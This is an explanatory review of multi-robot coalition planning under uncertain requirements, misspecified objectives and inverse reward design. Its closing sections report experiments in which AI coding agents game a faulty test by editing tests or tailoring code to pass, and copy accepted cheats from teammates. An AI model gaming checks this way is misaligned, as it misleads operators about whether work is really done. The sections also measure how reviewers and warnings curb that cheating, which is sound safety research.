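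In their work on robust scheduling, Fu and colleagues therefore judge a coalition by its worst cases. Their framework, CTAS (Capability-based robust Task Assignment and Scheduling), treats both traits and requirements as random quantities with known distributions. It penalises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that is common in finance. If Z is the requirement minus the coalition's total, CVaR is the average of Z over the worst share 1 − β of cases:

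CVaR(Z) = minimum over λ of [λ + (average of max(Z − λ, 0)) ÷ (1 − β)].

With β = 0.8, this covers the worst fifth of cases. For two rovers, λ = 0 gives the minimum, which is 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 kg.

| Rovers sent | Z if the debris weighs 40 kg | Z if it weighs 60 kg | Average Z | CVaR, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | −20 | 0 | −16 | 0 |
| 4 | −40 | −20 | −36 | −20 |

CTAS adds up the CVaR for every trait that each task requires, then searches for the plan with the lowest sum of risk, energy and time, using weights the operator chooses. A coalition's expected total must also cover the expected requirement. The expected weight of the debris is 44 kg, so CTAS would reject two rovers even without the risk penalty. If each rover carried 25 kg, two would pass this check, and the only reason to add a third would be the shortfall of 10 kg in the worst fifth of cases.

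The last row of the table shows that the CVaR can reward surplus agents. A fourth rover lowers it by as much as the third did, although three can already move either pile. If the operator's weights justify the energy the third rover uses, they also justify a fourth that uses no more. In a simulated mission published by Fu and colleagues, with 16 tasks and 21 agents, a plan that ignored risk sent one vehicle to make a delivery, with a 50 per cent chance of success. CTAS sent nine agents, apparently every one in the fleet that could deliver anything, although by the paper's figures two would have made success almost certain. The whole plan used only 5.3 per cent more energy, but the surplus would matter if those agents had other work. Counting negative values of Z as zero would remove this reward.

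CTAS scales well to large teams because it plans for types of agent first and then divides the routes among individuals. Given two minutes on a laptop, it found plans for up to 140 agents and 40 tasks. In most of these tests, penalising risk raised energy use by about 20 per cent and the average probability of success by about 35 per cent, but the latter is a relative increase from a low base. A plan that only just meets the expected requirement has an even chance of having enough of each trait, and the tasks needed two traits on average, so the probability without the penalty was about 0.25. Raising it by 35 per cent gives about 0.34, so a typical task would still probably fail.

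Fu and colleagues also compared CTAS with STRATA, the earlier trait-based method, in a simulated game of capture the flag. Each side divided 12 agents of four types between attack and defence. CTAS won more games than STRATA in repeated sets of 500. However, the researchers fixed the requirements, so the game tested only uncertain traits. Attackers had to be fast and have a combined health of at least 1,131. Going by the average traits, only two combinations of agents meet both conditions, so CTAS had very little to decide. STRATA's speed threshold let it send some slow agents to attack. Fu and colleagues suggest that this threshold and the risk penalty may both have contributed to the result, but the game doesn't show how much each mattered.

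### When caution lowers the chance of success

Redundancy requires spare agents. Suppose a pile weighs 60 kg and the operator can send only one of two coalitions, each of which carries 50 kg on average. The standard deviation of the total carried is 2 kg for coalition A and 10 kg for coalition B. If the totals follow a normal distribution, B moves the pile about 16 per cent of the time and A almost never does. Yet A has the better CVaR, because its average shortfall in the worst fifth of cases is 12.8 kg, compared with 24 kg for B.

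Rudolph, Chernova and Ravichandar (2021), in *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, explain that less variation makes success more likely when a coalition's expected total exceeds the requirement, while more variation helps when it falls short. They took the idea from research on foraging animals, which turn to riskier sources of food when the safe ones can't keep them alive. Their planner maximises the probability of success for whichever task is least likely to succeed, so it doesn't abandon one task to make another certain. In 100 simulated problems, it generally gave higher probabilities of success than planners that ignored or avoided variation, although it took about 3 seconds per problem instead of 0.4.

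Rudolph and colleagues assume that the requirement is known and only the traits vary. Their reasoning also applies when the requirement is uncertain, because success depends only on the difference between the traits and the requirement. CTAS would reject both A and B because neither meets the requirement on average, leaving the operator without a plan.

The better measure depends on the task. If the coalition clears rubble load by load, falling 10 kg short is better than falling 30 kg short, so CVaR is a sensible penalty. If it has to lift a steel beam, any shortfall leaves the beam where it is, so only the probability of lifting it matters.

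### Keeping help nearby

In the original debris example, the third rover has nothing to do four times out of five. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2025) proposes an algorithm called AURA that gives such a robot useful work in the meantime. In the paper's scenario, search robots look for people in a disaster area and debris robots clear rubble. A search may turn out to need a debris robot too. For each uncertain search, AURA uses the probability P that a debris robot will be needed and the time T it takes to find out after the search robot arrives.

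A robot earns the value v of a task, multiplied by a discount λ^t for the time t it takes, and earns nothing after the deadline. A debris robot can also earn a reward for future support. If it is the closest one available, its expected reward is

P × v × λ^t,

where t is now the time at which it could reach the search.

Suppose a search is worth 400 and needs a debris robot with probability 0.3, each debris site is worth 100, and λ is 0.99 per minute. A robot at the near site could reach the search in 2 minutes, while one at the far site would miss the deadline. For simplicity, the debris work carries no discount.

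| Where the debris robot goes | Debris work | Expected support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near site | 100 | 118 | 218 |
| The search itself, to wait | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Far site | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Working at the near site is almost as good for the search as waiting beside it, and the robot also clears some debris. If the search needs help, the nearest debris robot drops its own work at once, which makes sense because a search is worth four times as much. AURA still allows a robot to wait when there is no suitable site nearby. Without the near site, the robot in this example should wait if P is above 0.25 and go to the far site otherwise.

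### Why each bid has to count the whole team

AURA assigns the tasks by auction. A simple auction, in which each robot bids what a task is worth to itself, would send too many robots to the same search here. Suppose two sites are near the search, and the far site is close to another search that needs help with probability 0.2. A robot at the far site can expect about 100 + 80 = 180. Two debris robots that each count the support reward in full would both value the near sites at 218 and go there. But the first search needs only one helper, so the second robot adds only 100 to the team's total at a near site, compared with about 180 at the far one.

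Rossano and colleagues therefore set each bid to the change in the whole team's expected reward. To calculate this change, the algorithm goes through the combinations of searches that might need help. Four uncertain searches give 16 combinations. For each one, the algorithm works out which debris robot would reach each blocked search first, including cases where one robot helps at several searches in turn. When there are too many combinations, it uses a sample of 50.

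Only the team's highest bid wins each round, because two bids that would each improve the plan alone could make it worse if accepted together. Each new assignment changes the value of the other tasks, so robots can also bid for tasks that a teammate already holds, and swap.

Each accepted bid must raise the team's total by more than a set minimum. In the main simulation the minimum was 1 and the total could not exceed 4,000 (at most 400 for each of four searches, 400 for supporting each, and 100 for each of eight debris sites), so the auction had to stop after at most 4,000 accepted bids. The auction does not guarantee how good the final plan is. Auctions of this kind normally reach at least half the best possible value, but only if each extra task adds less than the one before. That condition can fail here because a debris site can become more valuable once a robot takes on the search next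 to it.

In that simulation, four search robots and four debris robots worked on 50 random maps, and AURA knew P in advance. AURA lost the least value at every probability tested. Planners that made little provision for blocked searches missed more searches. Redundant planners, which sent spare robots, missed almost none but cleared fewer debris sites in time. Rossano and colleagues put AURA's advantage over the redundant planners at up to 15 per cent, but describe this in one place as a gain in mission value and in another as a cut in the loss. The second would be a much smaller improvement. If a redundant planner loses 7 per cent of the mission's value, cutting that loss by 15 per cent recovers only about one percentage point.

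### Noticing that the requirement was wrong

Sometimes nobody expects a search to need a debris robot until the search robot gets stuck. AURA detects this by comparing expected with observed progress. Expected progress is the last observed progress plus one normal step. The algorithm keeps a feasibility score f, which starts at 1 and falls whenever progress is slower than expected:

new f = old f − b × (expected progress − observed progress).

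It then estimates the probability that the task needs help as P = 1 − g × f, and the time left before the team decides as T = f ÷ b. The designer chooses b and g. If the robot finds another way in, f goes back to 1. If f reaches 0, the team formally adds a debris robot to the requirement.

Suppose a normal step is one unit per second, g is 1 and the robot has been stuck for 40 seconds. With b = 0.01, f is 0.6, so P is 0.4 and the robot has 60 seconds left to find a way round. With b = 0.004, P is 0.16 and 210 seconds are left. The obstruction is the same in both cases, so P depends on the designer's settings as well as the situation. A debris robot can start moving closer while P is still rising, which saves the time the team would lose by waiting for f to reach 0.

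Rossano and colleagues tested this on 40 random maps with three search robots, three debris robots, three searches and seven debris sites. They used both settings of b, which give a stuck robot either a short or a long time to recover. The comparison included CTAS with a low and a high risk penalty; Robust CBBA, an older auction method that averages its bids over sampled outcomes; and a simple auction in which debris robots could bid to wait at searches.

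| Method | Value lost, short recovery time (%) | Value lost, long recovery time (%) | Searches missed, long recovery time | Debris sites missed, long recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust CBBA | 21.0 | 23.1 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| CTAS, low risk penalty | 16.4 | 17.3 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Simple auction with waiting | 10.8 | 10.5 | 0.11 | 1.56 |
| CTAS, high risk penalty | 7.3 | 7.4 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
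| AURA | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0.00 | 1.01 |

Preparing for a blocked search clearly helps, since AURA lost 14 to 18 percentage points less than Robust CBBA. Its lead over plain redundancy is small, at 0.7 points with the short recovery time and 2.1 points with the long one. A debris site was worth 100 out of a mission total of 1,900, so these leads amount to one extra site in about eight missions and two in five missions. Rossano and colleagues give no margin of error for these averages, so the smaller lead may be due to chance. AURA and CTAS with the high penalty both met every search deadline.

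The experiment also favoured AURA by using one number for two purposes. It set the level of f at which a search robot recovered, if it was going to, and also the probability that it would recover. On a map where the number was 0.4, robots recovered 40 per cent of the time and needed help the other 60 per cent, which matches AURA's estimate at that level when g = 1. In real rubble, the level and the probability need not match. For the comparison, Rossano and colleagues also changed Fu and colleagues' CTAS, adding deadlines and having it penalise roughly the average shortfall instead of the worst cases.

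Sending spare robots works about as well as AURA for an operator who cares mainly about the searches. AURA is worth the extra complexity when the helpers have valuable work close to the uncertain tasks. It also scales better than this version of CTAS, which reached its ten-minute time limit on missions with 20 or more tasks.

### Deciding whether the robot or the task is at fault

AURA's comparison of progress comes from *A Resilient and Energy-Aware Task Allocation Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2021). In that framework, slow progress lowers a robot's specialisation, a rating of how well it suits the task, and the team reallocates when the rating has dropped far enough. AURA instead treats slow progress as a sign that the task may need something more.

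When a single search robot makes slow progress, the team can't tell from that alone whether the robot has a broken wheel or rubble is blocking the entrance. If the wheel is broken, the team should send another search robot. If rubble is blocking the entrance, a second search robot will get stuck in the same place, so the team needs a debris robot.

Srikanthan, Mayya and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Coalition Formation in Heterogeneous Teams via Imitation Learning*, use a task monitor that measures robots' performance to detect which of their capabilities are compromised. For example, if every rover on a task slows down while the drones keep to schedule, the problem is probably ground mobility. The system then learns from demonstrations how experts reallocated robots after similar failures. Srikanthan and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. Because the system learns to map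 failures directly to reallocations, it may perform poorly with an unfamiliar team, as behavioural cloning does.

Once the team knows what has changed, it can repair its existing allocation instead of planning everything again. *D-ITAGS* (2022) presents a method for doing this after a failure or delay. Rossano and colleagues object that the method doesn't account for a robot solving the problem itself, for instance by driving round rubble.

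### Tasks that appear during the work

A team may also know what kind of work to expect but not how much. A rescue team can't tell how many people are trapped in a district until it has searched there. *HULK* (Luo, Li and Guo, 2026) plans for such cases at two levels. The upper level assigns tasks, such as searching a district, to subteams. At the lower level, each subteam explores its area to discover subtasks, such as individual victims to rescue, and divides them among its members in small batches.

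The upper level plans only a few tasks ahead, six in the main test. It replans when the team has finished more than half of those tasks, when a new mission arrives, or when a subteam can't find a workable plan. Each subteam must have enough agents for the most demanding task on its list. If every victim needs two rescuers, a subteam of four can help ten victims, though this takes longer than helping two. The team can therefore adapt much more easily to finding more work of a familiar kind than to finding that the work needs a different kind of agent.

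In a simulation with 80 agents, four missions arrived at random times and produced 30 tasks with 492 subtasks. HULK completed all of them and averaged 1.4 seconds per round of planning. Its missions took an average of 62.7 seconds from release to completion. Planning for all known tasks at once raised this average to 77.5 seconds and could take more than 15 minutes of computing, while assigning each subteam one task at a time raised it to 112.1 seconds. Two methods that assigned agents directly to subtasks averaged only 28.3 and 40.7 seconds, but they succeeded in only about 85 per cent of runs because they didn't allow for unknown subtasks. In runs with 150 agents and 80 tasks, where each agent had a 10 per cent chance of failing, HULK succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

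HULK never interrupts a task once it has started. This keeps the plan stable when there are many more tasks than subteams, but HULK can't move agents from a routine delivery to a search that finds more victims than expected. In that case, AURA would immediately reassign the nearest helper.

### What someone still has to know in advance

All of these methods depend on someone listing the possible needs beforehand. CTAS adds up risk only for the traits that a task is known to require. AURA allows each search at most one extra capability, and even when it works out the probability itself, a designer has already decided that a stuck search robot needs a debris robot. In HULK, agents know how many agents a subtask takes as soon as they discover it, which may be true of a parcel but not of a debris pile with a steel beam inside.

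The operator or designer also has to supply probabilities, unless the method estimates them during the work. They can be estimated from past missions or tests, but estimates from small samples are imprecise. If three of the last ten searches needed a debris robot, the true probability could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 per cent. In the earlier example, a debris robot with no site near the search should wait there if the probability is above 25 per cent, and ten searches are too few to tell whether it is. The estimate matters much less when there is a suitable site near the search. If the near and far sites are equally valuable, the robot should choose the near one whatever the probability. Even if the near site is worth 60 and the far one 100, the near one is better at any probability above about 10 per cent.

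AURA's sampling also assumes that each search needs help independently of the others. If four searches each need help with probability 0.3, this assumption implies that all four will need it less than 1 per cent of the time. But after an earthquake, the same aftershock might block every building or none, and all four would then need help 30 per cent of the time. A team that had placed one debris robot nearby would have far too few.

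Needs that nobody has listed get no cover. If a survivor is behind a steel door and the team has no cutting torch, neither a third rover nor a debris robot at the next site helps. The plan would still have shown a low CVaR or a high support reward, because neither calculation included the torch.

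## What happens when the team acts on a wrong requirement

If a recorded requirement is wrong and nobody knows it, the planner forms a coalition that meets that requirement and has no reason to prepare for anything else.

A required amount may be too low or too high, a trait may be missing, or the strategy may not work for the task. These errors differ most in how easily the operator notices them. If debris that weighs 40 kg has a recorded requirement of 20 kg, the planner sends one rover, which can't lift it, and the operator has an obvious reason to check the figure. If the recorded requirement is 60 kg, three rovers move the debris easily and nobody checks the figure. A search requirement that omits thermal imaging works until the first night when the available drones don't have thermal cameras. If the strategy is wrong, the coalition can match the requirement exactly and still fail. The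 drone strategy (3, 9) may suit open ground but not a building whose ceilings are too low to fly under, and an average of two good strategies may not suit any site.

### How an error in one task makes another fail

Suppose a team has five rovers, each with 3 units of sensing, 1 unit of mobility and 20 kg of payload. The debris task actually needs 40 kg of payload, which takes two rovers. The search task actually needs 9 units of sensing and 3 of mobility, which takes three. The table shows what happens if the planner meets one task's recorded requirement before turning to the other.

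| Recorded debris requirement | Rovers at debris | Rovers at search | Search totals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg | 2 | 3 | (9, 3) | Both succeed |
| 60 kg, debris first | 3 | 2 | (6, 2) | Search fails, debris has a rover to spare |
| 60 kg, search first | 2 | 3 | (9, 3) | Both succeed, though the plan shows a shortfall at the debris |
| 20 kg | 1 | 3 | (9, 3) | Debris fails, one rover stands idle |

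An understated requirement harms the task it describes. If the requirement is overstated, the harm falls on a later task, and only when agents are scarce. With a sixth rover, the 60 kg figure would do no harm.

A planner that considers both tasks at once can make the same mistake. Suppose it minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls. Sending three rovers to the debris leaves the search 3 units short on sensing and 1 short on mobility, for a total of 10. Sending two leaves the debris task 20 kg short, for a total of 400, so the planner sends three and the search fails. If the planner uses the same wrong figure but divides each shortfall by the requirement before squaring it, the totals are 0.22 for sending three and 0.11 for sending two, so it sends two and both tasks succeed.

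Because all the tasks draw on one team, an error in one requirement can affect tasks beyond the next one. Suppose the team has three drones as well as the five rovers, and must also survey the roofs, which takes 6 units of mobility, or two drones. With the correct debris figure, all three tasks succeed. With the incorrect figure of 60 kg, the debris task takes three rovers, and the search can then succeed only by using all three drones. The survey fails, although it is unrelated to the debris and the requirements for both the survey and the search are correct.

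The operator will probably look for the fault in the wrong place, because the debris task succeeded. The task's record now contains another coalition that carried 60 kg, so a method that learns from past allocations will again infer a requirement of 60 kg, at least until somebody tries two rovers. Progress monitoring like AURA's also misses the error, because it reacts only when work is slower than expected. A monitor that also reported unexpectedly light work could release the third rover in time to join the search.

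### When the objective omits something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how bad an omission can become when a system optimises hard enough. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U is continuous and rises strictly with each of them.
- One constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C is also continuous and rises strictly with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up some of the limit.
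- The robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises strictly with each of those.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. None of the four can be negative, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system optimizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four equal 5. But the proxy can still improve, so the system continues until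 revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

The first theorem states that if the system settles in one state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest value. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

That alone need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which utility ends up at or below any chosen level u, however low. The first is that the possible states with utility of at least u always form a compact set, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

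In the proof, a state is acceptable if its utility is at least u. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy by shifting a little from an omitted attribute to a mentioned one. The new state has a higher proxy value than any acceptable state, so it is unacceptable. The robot keeps pursuing the highest proxy value it can reach, so it ends up in an unacceptable state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness some proxy and some path avoid this outcome.

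Both proofs depend on the attributes sharing a constraint. If each attribute had its own budget, reducing diversity would free no resources for advertising, so the robot would gain nothing by doing it. The robot reduces attributes missing from its objective only because that frees resources for the ones in it.

### How far the theorem applies to coalitions

In the proof's terms, the pool of agents is a shared limit, and a trait or task the operator didn't list is an omitted attribute. Suppose a team has six rovers, and one of them waits at the entrance to relay radio messages, a job the operator never listed. If meeting the recorded requirements took all six rovers, the relay would lose its rover for the reason given in the proof.

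But the debris and the search need only five rovers. Under minimum matching, a planner gains nothing from exceeding (9, 3) or 40 kg, so it has no reason to take the sixth. The theorem assumes that more always scores higher on the proxy, which is false when thresholds are fixed. Fixed thresholds also make the operator's real utility jump instead of rising smoothly. Because agents come in whole numbers, the small exchange used in the proof may not be possible. A task that gets no agents fails, which limits the loss unless failure has terrible consequences.

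The theorem is more relevant to methods that reward surplus, such as CTAS, which could send the relay rover to the debris. CMTAB's scores may also keep rising with more traits. Neither method satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, but both can score higher by taking agents from work that the objective omits.

The theorem doesn't cover the 60 kg error. Both tasks were on the list in that example, and only an amount was wrong.

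Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave unchanged every attribute the objective omits, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. For coalitions, this would mean moving agents only with the operator's approval, which protects the relay without anyone having to list it. The second is to let the person update the objective as the work proceeds. This guarantees improvement if the objective covers what the person currently cares about most, the robot wastes nothing, and the world changes slowly compared with how often the person checks. A planner that reassigned one or two rovers at a time and waited for approval would come close to this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their paper with other work on limiting how hard a system optimises an objective that may be wrong.

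### Treating the recorded requirement as evidence

Both remedies need either restraint or a person who keeps watching. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes instead that the robot should treat its objective as uncertain from the start. A designer chooses a reward function with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in them. The robot should therefore treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, and rely on it only in those situations.

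Their model assumes that a designer is more likely to state a reward that works well in the training environment:

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the expected intended reward from the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment. A higher β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward. If two intended rewards would have led to the same behaviour in training, the stated reward isn't enough to determine which one the designer meant.

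Suppose an operator recorded (9, 3) for the search after working only in buildings with level floors. The requirement doesn't cover rough ground, and it doesn't show whether the search needs robots that can climb over rubble, because on level floors the same searches would have succeeded either way. At a site covered in rubble, a planner that takes the requirement literally may send wheeled rovers. A cautious planner would send tracked ones or ask the operator.

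The planner's caution depends on how it uses the probabilities. Suppose wheeled rovers are worth 100 if the search needs no climbing and nothing if it does, while slower tracked rovers are worth 80 either way. If the planner assigns a 10 per cent chance to climbing being needed, wheeled rovers have the higher expected value, at 90 compared with 80. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case among a sample of possible rewards, which favours tracked rovers whenever the sample includes a reward for a search that needs climbing. They reject maximising the expected reward because that is equivalent to planning with a single average reward, which ignores the uncertainty.

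The same reasoning can help with the five rovers. Suppose the operator could have recorded either 40 or 60 kg for the debris, both are equally likely to be the real requirement, a successful task is worth 100, β is 0.05, and earlier teams had plenty of rovers. If the debris needs 60 kg, recording 40 would have caused failures, so the operator records 60 with a probability of 99.3 per cent. If the debris needs only 40 kg, either figure would have worked, so the probability is 50 per cent. A record of 60 kg therefore leaves about a one in three chance that 40 is enough. If both tasks are equally valuable, it is better to send two rovers to the debris than three, because the search is then certain to succeed and the debris task might too, whereas with three the debris task would succeed but the search would certainly fail.

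If earlier teams had been just as short of rovers, an inflated figure would have made their searches fail, and the operator would probably have corrected it. The chance that 40 kg is enough then drops to about 1 per cent. The planner therefore needs to know both the figure the operator recorded and how many agents earlier teams had, which expert demonstrations often omit.

### Experiments and limits of inverse reward design

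Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid called Lavaland. A designer chose a reward for crossing dirt and grass to reach a target, but forgot about lava, which covered 5 per cent of the squares in the test maps. A robot that followed the reward as written often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning largely avoided it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings from each square. It still avoided the lava fairly well when the reward used the raw readings. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it labelled some lava squares "target". A coalition planner faces a similar problem if it receives only the label "building search" for a site and not the survey photographs.

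Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. In coalition formation, caution about one task can hurt others. Sending tracked rovers to one search in case it needs climbing leaves fewer for another search that certainly needs it. A planner that prepared every task for its worst case could run out of agents, just as overstated requirements use up the five rovers.

The method also works only if its list of possible rewards includes something close to the intended one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that this list can include rewards the designer could not have stated. If an operator's form has boxes for sensing and mobility but none for climbing, the planner can still consider requirements that include climbing, provided someone has thought of climbing or supplied readings from which the planner can infer it. The published experiments use rewards that are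 weighted sums, which can't represent a minimum requirement. They also assume that designers make simple, unbiased errors, which rules out an operator who always asks for more than the task needs, just to be safe.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes three ways to be cautious: planning for the worst case at each step, planning for the worst case over the whole route, and comparing each state with a familiar baseline. The step-by-step version was more robust in Lavaland. The equivalent for coalitions would be to consider the worst case separately for each task, but this is also the version most likely to exhaust the pool.

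Nobody seems to have published a version of inverse reward design for several agents. The closest method is perhaps that of *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), which infers a reward for each agent from demonstrations and so can't interpret a requirement that an operator has written down. The paper argues that the gap between learned and intended objectives is larger with several agents than with one, partly because each agent learns while the others change their behaviour.

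### When the test for "done" is wrong

A team of AI agents often runs a check, such as a set of software tests, to decide whether a task is finished. In effect the check is the recorded requirement, and it can differ from what the operator wants. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined what teams do when the two differ. The 17 preregistered experiments used six models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it took part in.

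Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and an agent cheated if it did either to pass. The instructions also told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the problem. In most team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. The system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

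The figures below come from separate experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna.

| What the agent had in view | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7 |
| The task and a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44 |
| A team record with no accepted cheat | 44 |
| A team record with one accepted cheat | 96 |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68 |
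| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34 |

The second row may matter most to operators. Explaining how the check worked was enough to make many agents aim for the check instead of the intended result, even though no teammate had cheated yet and the instructions still included the rule against cheating. Similarly, an operator might tell a search team that a room counts as searched once it is ticked on the map, and find that some agents tick rooms from the doorway.

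Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted made agents far more likely to cheat. In live teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because if one agent cheated on a problem, its teammates would probably have done so anyway. For the results in the table, Vaid avoided this bias by planting the records and varying only their contents. One accepted cheat also raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent with GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent with GPT-5.6-Terra.

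Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Models evidently differ, but which ones behave better may depend on the setting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

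Vaid also placed 256 agents in networks where each could see six neighbours' unlabelled code. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Seeing honest code fail may explain some of this cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. Team size alone made almost no difference, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record.

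Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, against 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Replacing agents between tasks, as coalition formation often does, may therefore limit the spread of cheating.

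These agents had a written statement of the operator's intent, the rule against cheating. The experiments therefore show what agents do when a wrong check conflicts with a clear instruction. They don't show how agents would behave if the check were the only statement of what the operator wanted, as it is when a requirement omits rough ground. An honest agent in the experiments could prove that the test was wrong by working out the answer, but an agent given only the requirement (9, 3) can't tell that it came from level floors.

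A faulty check can also affect who joins the team. Hu and colleagues had coordinating models choose one of four agents for each task, based partly on each agent's record of passing an automatic check. Several coordinators more often chose an agent that exploited the check than its honest counterpart. In the trait model's terms, the check had inflated the agent's recorded abilities, so the error would carry over to later coalitions even after someone corrected the task.

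### When colleagues supply the wrong information

A team can also go wrong with a correct requirement if its members misreport the facts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Perfect Teammates* with UnCoBench, a set of 1,000 decision problems. In each problem, a main agent has to decide whether any of three candidates meets every listed condition and, if so, calculate a figure for it. Five to seven other agents hold the facts in their private records.

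Each problem has four versions. In one, every colleague answers properly, and in the other three, one colleague at first answers about the wrong context, gives too little detail, or doesn't reply. As an example of the wrong context, a job may require a background check from March 2026, but the colleague reports that a candidate failed the check in April. A careless main agent then rejects someone who passed in March. The main agent can always get the right information by asking again.

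| Main agent | All reliable (%) | Wrong context (%) | Too little detail (%) | No reply at first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |

Most of the 13 models coped well when a colleague didn't reply, but badly when a colleague gave a plausible answer to the wrong question. GPT-5.6 Sol asked no corrective question in more than half of the wrong-context problems. Accuracy fell further when three colleagues had different faults in the same problem, ranging from 5.8 to 45.2 per cent across the six models shown.

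Adding a general warning to the instructions that some colleagues might be unreliable hardly helped. It changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points on problems with one unreliable colleague or none. More specific help worked much better. When the researchers told six models which reply was at fault and how to correct it, four nearly matched their normal accuracy on wrong-context problems. The other two still did badly, so spotting the mistake was not their only difficulty.

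The conditions in these problems are always complete and correct, so the study tests how agents handle wrong facts, not wrong requirements. But a requirement copied from another site resembles those wrong facts, since both are plausible answers from the wrong context. An agent that doesn't notice that a background check is from April may well not notice that 60 kg was the weight of last month's debris. Nobody has tested this directly. A wrong requirement would be harder to notice, because the agent would have no correct written condition to check it against, as the main agent in UnCoBench does for each reply.

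### Whether extra agents catch the error

More agents give a team more chances to notice a mistake. If five reviewers each independently have a 30 per cent chance of missing a wrong requirement, all five will miss it only about once in 400 cases. But if they all check the plan against the same record of 60 kg, they may all approve three rovers, and are then no better than one reviewer.

Vaid's experiments show both outcomes. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents that cheated. It could compare the code with the written rule, so it didn't have to rely on the faulty test alone. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when those agents stayed silent.

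Warnings worked better when they came early and when there was more than one. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record showed an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent did if the system had already accepted that cheat. In another test with unlabelled code, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody gave a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning written as a note above an honest agent's code in the shared record made almost no difference. Agents that doubt a requirement should therefore tell their teammates directly, before the system accepts any work based on it.

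Agents can also still see a bad result after the reviewer catches it. A third of the agents that saw a cheat after the reviewer rejected it still cheated, probably in part because the record contained a method that worked. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might prevent this, but Vaid didn't test it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real cases where unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between agents, and there is no evidence so far that any agent reported it.

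Reviewers also make mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that separate verifiers blocked most exploits but also rejected some genuine solutions, and that most verifiers let more exploits through when they could see that the work had passed the faulty check. An operator who wants an independent opinion should therefore hide the check's result from the reviewer and supply the original order instead. For the five rovers, the reviewer would need the photographs of the debris, or a weight measured by the first rover to lift part of it, because the reviewer can't use the recorded 60 kg to check whether that figure is right.
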